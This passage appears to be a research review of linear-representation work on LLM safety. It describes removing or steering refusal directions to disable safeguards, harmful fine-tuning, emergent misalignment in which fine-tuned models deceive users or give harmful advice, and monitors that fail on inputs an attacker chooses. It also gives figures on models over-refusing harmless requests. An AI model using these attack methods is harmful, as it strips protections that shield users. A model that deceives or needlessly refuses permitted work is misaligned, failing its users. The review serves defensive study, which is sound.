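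The methods also led to different behaviour. Gemma gave harmful answers to 44.2% of one set of jailbreak prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 38.6% after training with reasoning and 3.4% after ORPO. But after ORPO it also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 0.8% after training with reasoning. Steering Llama by adding the refusal direction at a strength of 10 reduced its accuracy on a general-knowledge test to between 0% and 4%, regardless of the training method, while Gemma's accuracy stayed stable at the strengths tested.

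### Training refusal to survive ablation

If training can concentrate refusal, it may also be able to spread it out deliberately. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) apply the safety engineering principle that a system should default to denial when part of it fails. They want a model to keep refusing even if a jailbreak suppresses one of its refusal directions.

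Their method repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments. They search for a refusal direction with the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues, add it to the list of directions found so far, and train the model to refuse harmful requests while all of them are ablated. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the ablation is

x ← x − QQᵀx

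The model must then learn another way to refuse. A second loss term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

Coalson and Hong tested five models with six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average success rate of the attacks, the share of 50 harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered, and a score out of 10 for conversation quality. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

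| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

The main drawback is over-refusal. On average, the models answered 80% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, down from 92%. Coalson and Hong report a compliance rate of 88.5%, but that figure also includes ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. The drop may be larger on other sensitive topics, because the training data included 200 requests from the same test set. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point in every model.

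The best competing defence, which trains models to resist harmful changes to their activations, had an average attack success rate of 2.1%, not significantly different from the new method's 1.6%. But models with that defence answered only 61% of the harmless requests in the test shown in the table, so the new method's clearer advantage is less over-refusal.

After Llama 3 8B's last round of training, which ablated all ten listed directions, ablating them again raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong instead ablated only the newest direction in each round, ablating all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%. A model can therefore learn to refuse without directions that would otherwise be necessary. A single direction might still disable refusal, however, because the model was trained with only these ten ablated and may have learned an eleventh.

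The last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find. An undiscovered linear direction would also explain this. If Coalson and Hong are right, training against linear attacks could make refusal harder to remove and to inspect with linear tools.

### Can a defence protect a safety subspace?

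Fine-tuning a chat model often weakens its safety, even when the new data are harmless. Some proposed defences identify the directions in the model's weights that safety depends on and keep later updates away from them. For this to work, those directions must matter more for safety than for learning useful skills.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They also built candidates from models trained only on safe replies. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful replies and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace.

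The subspace contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the maths update, and no more of either than random subspaces of equal size did. A subspace specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful update. Ponkshe and colleagues report that the part of each update inside the subspace was unusually effective, improving maths after training on maths and increasing harm after training on harmful replies. The advantage over random subspaces was often small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, one of the random controls scored slightly higher than the candidate subspace.

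Another experiment used a training mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful replies, which is closer to the situation a defence would face. Removing the part of the update in the candidate subspace made the model less harmful but also worse at maths. Removing random directions reduced harm by a similar amount, with a less sharp drop in maths accuracy. A defence that blocks the candidate directions therefore works much like training the model less, because it limits how much the model changes without selecting the harmful changes.

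The tests in activation space are less convincing. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of variation for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped, sometimes more than those for two sets of harmful prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but overlap doesn't imply this. Suppose harmless prompts have activations (t, −1) and harmful ones (t, 1), where t represents the topic and varies from −10 to 10. Both sets vary mainly along (1, 0), so their main directions overlap completely, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. The tests on weights have the same problem, because a small safety component could lie outside the main directions.

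In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three base models for a small set of neurons that would produce refusals by itself and whose removal would make the model comply. Removing the neurons they found, under 1% of the total, raised the rate of harmful answers by 43 to 56 percentage points. The base models already refused some harmful requests, so refusal training doesn't create the behaviour from nothing.

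They then restricted safety training to those neurons. With supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.7% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 17.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and refused only 1.6% of harmless requests instead of 18.8%. The choice of neurons mattered, because training an equally large random set gave a harmful answer rate of about 20%, averaged over four runs. But in another test the model still answered 62% of the harmful requests, barely fewer than the base model (64.5%) and more than after ordinary fine-tuning (50.5%). It may have refused fewer harmless requests partly because it had become less cautious about that type of request.

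These results don't contradict the tests on weights, because choosing where to put safety training is a different problem from protecting it afterwards. Yu and colleagues also ran separate searches that found sets of neurons overlapping by only 26%, although each set could produce refusals. Freezing one set would therefore leave many neurons in the others free to change. A defence that protects a subspace or a circuit should be judged on whether it preserves refusal after harmful fine-tuning while still letting the model learn useful skills, and whether it does both better than a random restriction of the same size.

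### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

In the first reported case of emergent misalignment, training on insecure code made models give toxic or otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions. Researchers later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that models trained on different datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. According to the review of ablation evidence in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one such direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at only one layer reduced them to 4%. All the models came from the same original model, so the similarity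 is between different changes to one network. Soligo and colleagues also acknowledged that the full representation might have several dimensions.

Different computations can produce similar directions, so Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on the medical, financial and sports data. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies. Steering with this direction at layer 23 increased misaligned answers in all three models.

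Haseeb and Tahir then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. If the five heads for each model were picked at random from the 368, the chance of even one appearing in all three sets would be less than 1 in 1,000. That calculation overstates the evidence, because some heads may have a large effect after any fine-tuning, and the researchers used the same replies to compute all three directions.

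The causal test avoids much of this problem. As each model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its five heads with those from the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
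| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers didn't become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, they recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned replies.

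This is the best recent evidence that a linear direction can lead researchers to a shared cause of misalignment. The direction came from comparing whole replies, yet researchers used it to find five heads, and replacing those heads removed roughly three quarters of the misaligned answers in two of the models. The effect was smaller in the medical model, and 11% to 23% of answers remained misaligned across the three models, so other parts of the model contribute too. The test used nine prompts and copies of one original model. It also replaced the heads' entire outputs. Replacing only the component along the direction would show how much of the effect is due to the direction.

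### Where the direction stops transferring

All three of those datasets consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared directions from a wider range of data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average cosine between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Format accounted for some of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the new direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction. Such format changes also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

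Weaker misalignment could make a direction harder to estimate and so lower its cosine similarity with the others. But estimation error alone is a less natural explanation for why ablating the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice increased its misaligned answers, while ablating that model's own direction reduced them.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) seems to find the opposite, a direction common to insecure code and toxic replies. Giordani computed it differently, from how instruction training had changed a Qwen coding model's activations on the two kinds of text. Those changes could include anything that distinguishes a chat model from its base version, such as conversational style. The shared direction may therefore reflect part of the original safety training without being the direction along which later fine-tuning makes models misaligned.

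A single misalignment rate can also hide differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A direction shared by two such models might explain their overall rates but not why one deceives users and the other encourages dangerous activities.

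A misalignment direction from one model is a reasonable first check on another model that started from the same weights and was trained on similar data. If the data are unknown or have a different format, a low reading is weak evidence that the model is safe, and ablating the direction could make the model's behaviour worse.

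## Alignment arguments built on linear models

How much it matters that a direction is incomplete or fails to transfer depends on the safety argument that relies on it. Some arguments need only an average effect, such as a vector that makes most answers safer, or a local effect that holds for small changes. Others need a direction that accounts for the whole behaviour and has the same meaning in every context. Many of the findings on refusal and honesty undermine only the second kind of argument.

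### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a solution to superposition would let researchers list all of a model's features and check whether any is dangerous. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A full list would also include features that become active only in rare situations. The argument has four premises:

1. The model represents everything relevant to its safety as directions.
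2. Researchers can find all of these directions.
3. Each direction has one meaning, which researchers can work out.
4. If the model is dangerous, at least one direction looks dangerous by itself.

If all four are true, a list without dangerous features shows that the model is safe.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith argues that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a feature. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search through possible positions favours it, and no single part of the program holds the reason. Many animals likewise behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal anywhere. If a language model pursued a harmful goal through many separate habits, researchers looking for a direction that represents the goal might find nothing.

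Smith uses the chess program only to show that such cases are possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. But in his later review of the essay, he thinks one objection is probably fatal to the version in which every feature has a human meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we must still explain how the rest of the model understands that feature. Adding another feature only repeats the question, so the explanation must end in computation that no feature represents. Smith still thinks sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model.

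Even if a model used only directions, researchers could identify the wrong ones. For example, a sparse autoencoder could describe each of the earlier requests to promote or prevent infection or vaccination with two active latents, such as "promote" and "infection", or with a single latent for the combination. Its training rewards having few active latents, so it will tend to learn the four combinations, even if later layers use the two parts separately. Activations also contain patterns from the data that the model never uses, and an autoencoder may learn those too.

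Both problems come from studying activations without checking how the model uses them. Researchers can reduce these problems by fitting features to several layers at once or by analysing the weights, which determine what the model computes. But they can't tell from the weights alone what a computation is about. The same weights might separate dangerous requests from safe ones or sort recipes by cuisine, depending on the inputs, so researchers still need activations from real text to interpret what they find.

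The assumption that danger shows up in a single feature is also doubtful. In the infection example, neither "promote" nor "infection" is dangerous on its own, because harm depends on the combination. Checking combinations soon becomes impractical, since a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Feature labels can also be misleading. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder latent that most often broke refusal seemed to represent verbs such as "might". A reviewer who saw only that label would probably have approved it.

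A partial list of a model's features can still reveal a danger nobody had noticed. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because the dangerous part may be missing, mislabelled or spread over several individually harmless features. A list of what a model represents also doesn't directly show which values the model lacks.

### Why a little steering might be cheap

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved two theorems that seem to support weak steering. The benefit to alignment grows roughly in proportion to steering strength r at first, while the loss of helpfulness grows with r². Halving the strength would then halve the benefit but reduce the loss to a quarter, so at low strengths the benefit should exceed the loss.

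The theorems rest on three assumptions about the change that steering causes in the final activation:

- The length of the change is λr, so it grows in proportion to the steering strength.
- On any question about the target behaviour, each unit of change raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least Δ.
- On unrelated questions, each unit of change shifts the scores of the likely answers at random, with standard deviation σ.

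A model gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Adding Δλr to the gap between aligned and misaligned answers therefore multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλr):

odds(r) ≥ odds(0) · e^(Δλr)

Wolf and colleagues measure alignment by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one. In terms of B, the result is

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + artanh B(0))

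The theorem as printed omits the division by 2, but the proof includes it. The curve is almost straight when B is near zero and flattens as B approaches 1.

When steering shifts the log-odds randomly, the average loss in the probability of the correct answer grows roughly with the square of the shift, because increases and decreases mostly cancel. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, and steering raises or lowers the log-odds by 0.5 with equal chance. The probability of the correct answer becomes 0.937 or 0.845. The average is 0.891, a loss of 0.009, which is much smaller than the change on any individual question. If the shift is 1 instead of 0.5, the average is 0.864, and the loss is about four times as large.

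For the general case, Wolf and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds for most questions:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + (λσβr)²/2)]

Here P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, and c and β depend on the question. In the table's example, the model starts with 25% aligned answers and P₀ = 0.9, with Δλ = 1, c = 0.5 and λσβ = 0.4. These constants are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues report.

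| Steering strength r | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 74.6% |

The last column gives only an upper bound on accuracy. The bound starts above the true value of 90% and doesn't fall below 90% until r is about 3.5. The theorem would also hold for a model that answered half of the questions correctly at r = 1. It therefore proves that strong steering reduces accuracy, but the claim that weak steering reduces it only slightly depends on experiments.

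Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B to refuse harmful requests and reject racist statements, and the chat version to do the opposite. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of B, while the probability of correct answers to questions on law, medicine and computer science fell only modestly. Performance on coding problems was also highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction.

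The alignment curves looked like the predicted tanh, but this is weak evidence that the formula holds for each question. In the tests with harmful requests, the model always gave its most likely reply, so for each request it switched between refusal and compliance at a particular steering strength. The average over 100 requests was smooth because these switches happened at different strengths. A direct estimate of Δλ gave 0.1 to 0.4, well below the 0.5 to 3 that fitted the curves. At Δλ = 0.2, a strength of 2.5 is only guaranteed to raise the share of aligned answers from 25% to 35%. Even this overstates the guarantee, because the estimate used the average gap between aligned and misaligned answers, and the proof requires the smallest.

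Anti-steerable inputs, such as those Tan and colleagues found, contradict the assumption about the target behaviour. If the assumption held on every question, steering would never make an answer less aligned. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of their result that tolerates some misclassified answers, but it requires those answers to have low probability, so it doesn't help when the vector favours the most likely bad answer.

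The assumption of random side effects fits some tests better than others. On knowledge questions, the shifts in the ten most likely answers did look random. But the couplings between behaviours that Ong and colleagues found were systematic and close to linear. A systematic side effect doesn't shrink faster than the benefit as steering gets weaker. If g is the gain per unit of strength, s the systematic harm and d the random damage, the net benefit is roughly

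(g − s)r − dr²

The argument for weak steering assumes that s is zero. With g = 3 and d = 0.5, the best strength is then 3 and the net benefit is 4.5. If s is 1, the best strength falls to 2 and the net benefit to 2. If s is larger than g, any amount of steering does more harm than good. This may be true of Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector for Llama-3-8B, which prevented some mistaken refusals but added far more unsafe answers.

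Wolf and colleagues also conclude that strong enough steering guarantees an aligned response to any adversarial prompt. This requires the final activation to keep moving as the steering strength r increases. They observed movement proportional to r only when r was small, and Llama 2 rescales its final activation before scoring tokens, which limits how far it can move.

Linear models still support a claim about averages. If a vector improves the target behaviour on average and has little systematic effect on anything else important, adding it at low strength is likely to be worthwhile. A developer can estimate both effects at low strength before relying on the vector, and should also count the inputs on which the model's behaviour gets worse.

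### Do wider activations make models easier to attack?

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) use the linear account to argue that scaling up models makes them more vulnerable. Larger models usually have wider activations, with more numbers in each. Teo and colleagues argue that abstract concepts, including safety, become clear directions only when activations are wide enough, and that attackers can exploit those directions by steering. By this argument, narrowing the activations should protect models.

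They tested the effect of width with prompts that describe positive or negative emotions, because the smallest models had no safety-trained versions. In the last layer, the two sets of prompts formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 numbers per activation but overlapped in smaller models. Linear probes also classified new emotions more accurately in models with more than about 2,000 numbers per activation. But the models came from different families and differed in training and total size, so width may not be the cause. Refusal also has usable directions in narrower models. Wollschläger and colleagues found several in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 1,536 numbers per activation.

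The theoretical part uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most L, and N normally distributed activations with D entries each, it is at most about

L√(D/N)

Reducing D from 4,096 to 2,048 lowers this limit by 29%. Teo and colleagues infer that an effective steering vector should be harder to find in the smaller space.

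The ability to fit random labels is mainly a risk of overfitting, so it doesn't imply that wider activations make a model easier to steer. With more dimensions and the same data, an attacker is more likely to find a direction that separates the training prompts by chance and fails on new ones. A real refusal direction needs very few dimensions. Steering would work perfectly even if each activation were a single number, +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones.

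Teo and colleagues tested two defences. One applies a random projection inside an attention head, shrinking the vectors that determine which tokens the head reads from. The other inserts a bottleneck after the first layer, which compresses each activation to fewer dimensions and expands it again. They fine-tuned the altered models on refusals, adding ordinary answers for the bottleneck models, and then attacked each one by steering it with a refusal direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models refused under this attack.

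| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 41% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 66% | 37% | 14% |
| The same, with random projection | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals and answers | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| The same, with a bottleneck | 95% | 82% | 23% |

Both defences clearly did more than fine-tuning alone, though the bottleneck helped Qwen only a little. With random projection, Llama refused 28% of harmless requests even without an attack, up from none, and both Llama and Gemma became much worse at database queries, summaries and maths. With the bottleneck, Llama kept most of its abilities and refused no harmless requests unless it was under attack.

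These results are poor evidence for the theory about width. The random projection leaves the residual stream, where the attacker adds the steering vector, at its full size. The bottleneck compresses the activation only once, and every later layer can write in any direction again. Placement also mattered when the number of dimensions stayed the same. Llama refused between 55% and 94% of harmful requests under attack, depending on which of eight attention heads had the projection. It refused 95% with the bottleneck after the first layer but only 45% with the same bottleneck after the last layer, fewer than with fine-tuning alone.

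A comparison with an inserted component that doesn't reduce the number of dimensions would show whether compression matters. Researchers could also attack the protected models with an optimised refusal direction, since a defence might work only against a direction calculated as a difference in means. The practical claim that retraining an altered model can make it harder to steer is more plausible, because it fits the evidence that training changes how refusal is arranged and doesn't depend on the theory about width.

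### How training on refusals can cause over-refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear theory of training to explain why models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, even when the training data contain correct answers to such requests. According to the theory, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes models more likely to refuse these harmless ones.

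For a harmless request x, they define the preference for refusal as

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful reply | x)

Let g′ be the gradient of the training loss for the refusal, g the gradient for the helpful reply, and ḡ the average gradient for harmful requests with refusals as their targets. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a small step on the harmful requests changes the weights by −ηḡ, where η is the learning rate. Since each loss is a negative log-probability, the gradient of m is g − g′, and

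change in m ≈ η(g′ − g)·ḡ

To first order, the preference for refusal rises if the dot product is positive. This approximation holds for any smooth model if the step is small enough, so it doesn't require refusal to be a direction in the activations.

Chen and colleagues then split the dot product into two parts. A is the part within the ten main directions of the harmful gradients, and R is the rest. If A > |R|, the step must increase the preference for refusal, to first order. For example, let the main direction be the first coordinate, with

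ḡ = (3, 1), g′ − g = (1, 2.5)

Then A = 3 and R = 2.5, and with η = 0.01 the preference rises by 0.055. The condition is stricter than necessary. If g′ − g were (1, 4), A would still be 3 but R would be 4, so the condition would fail even though the preference would rise by more.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the condition holds on 200 new harmless requests in each of three models, after each of five training epochs and with five random seeds. It held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the requests, with no sign of a decline during training.

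The researchers also took a real step and compared the actual change in m with the predicted change. The rank correlation was only 0.24 to 0.37, which is surprisingly low because a linear approximation should be accurate for such a small step. Curvature could explain the low correlation, and so could rounding error, since they trained the models in a low-precision number format. The theory seems to identify a real tendency, but it predicts poorly which requests the step will affect most.

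Chen and colleagues expected R to be small because the ten main directions contain 82% to 89% of the squared length of ḡ. But the measured median ratio of A to |R| was only 1.16 to 1.25, so |R| is typically more than three quarters as large as A. R can be large because g′ − g lies mostly outside the main directions. In the numerical example, the first coordinate contains 90% of the squared length of ḡ, and the ratio is 1.2.

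Another experiment examined why the harmful gradients are so concentrated. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top ten directions contained 78% of the squared length of gradients for harmful requests with refusals, 57% for harmless requests with the same refusals, and 29% for harmless requests with helpful answers. Repetitive refusals therefore explain some of the concentration, as Labunets' work on first tokens would suggest. The remaining difference may come from how harmful requests interact with refusals, or from similarities among the harmful requests.

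The proposed remedy removes the part of each harmless request's gradient g that lies in the ten main directions and leaves the gradients from harmful requests unchanged. To first order, this helps if the removed part would have raised the probability of refusal more than that of the helpful reply, which was true for 69.5% to 76.1% of requests. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the remedy raised the share that the models answered from 58–66% to 66–72%, while scores on a jailbreak test changed by at most one point. These results support the theory only indirectly, because the remedy changes how the model learns from harmless requests and not how it learns from harmful ones.

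Ordinary fine-tuning with correct answers lowered the average preference for refusal by 0.24 to 0.31, and the remedy lowered it by only a further 0.025 to 0.055. After either kind of training, the models on average favoured the helpful reply. Chen and colleagues accept that the pull from harmful requests may not be the only cause of over-refusal.

Researchers could check other linear premises in the same way, by stating each premise as a condition on individual inputs, counting how often it holds on new inputs, and comparing the predicted change with the actual change. For Wolf and colleagues' theorem, they would report the share of questions on which steering raises the probability of every likely aligned answer relative to that of every likely misaligned one.

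### Where optimists and pessimists share a premise

The table compares these arguments with two other common claims, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

| Argument | What it needs | Evidence against that premise | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full list of features would show that a model is safe | A complete set of directions with fixed meanings | Harm can depend on combinations, and labels can miss a latent's effects | A list can reveal some dangers |
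| Weak steering gives more benefit than cost | A benefit on every input and only random side effects | Anti-steerable inputs and coupled behaviours | Weak steering can pay off on average |
| Wider activations make models easier to attack | Clear safety directions only in wide activations | Refusal directions in narrower models | Retraining can block some steering attacks |
| Training on refusals encourages over-refusal | A local effect of small training steps | The condition fails on 16–30% of requests, and predictions of size are poor | A likely contributor to over-refusal |
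| A probe along one direction will catch a model's lies | A direction with the same meaning in every context | Honesty probes that reverse with the role or conversation | Detection on inputs like the training data |
| Safety is only one direction deep | One direction that accounts for all refusals | Refusals that survive ablation, and several working directions | One vector can disable most refusals in many open models |

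The claim that safety is only one direction deep combines two ideas. The first is that an attacker with a model's weights can usually stop it from refusing by ablating a single vector. This only requires ablation to work on average, which Arditi and colleagues showed in 13 models. The second is that safety training produced no other safeguards. This requires the direction to account for all refusals, and the refusals that survived ablation in Llama-2 and in Coalson and Hong's retrained models are evidence against that.

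If linear directions are incomplete, a probe along one direction may not catch every lie, and removing one direction may not remove all of a model's safeguards. This incompleteness is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can try several vectors on a downloaded model and keep whichever works best, so a good average effect is enough. A monitor has to work on inputs its designers did not choose, including those an attacker selected because the monitor fails on them.
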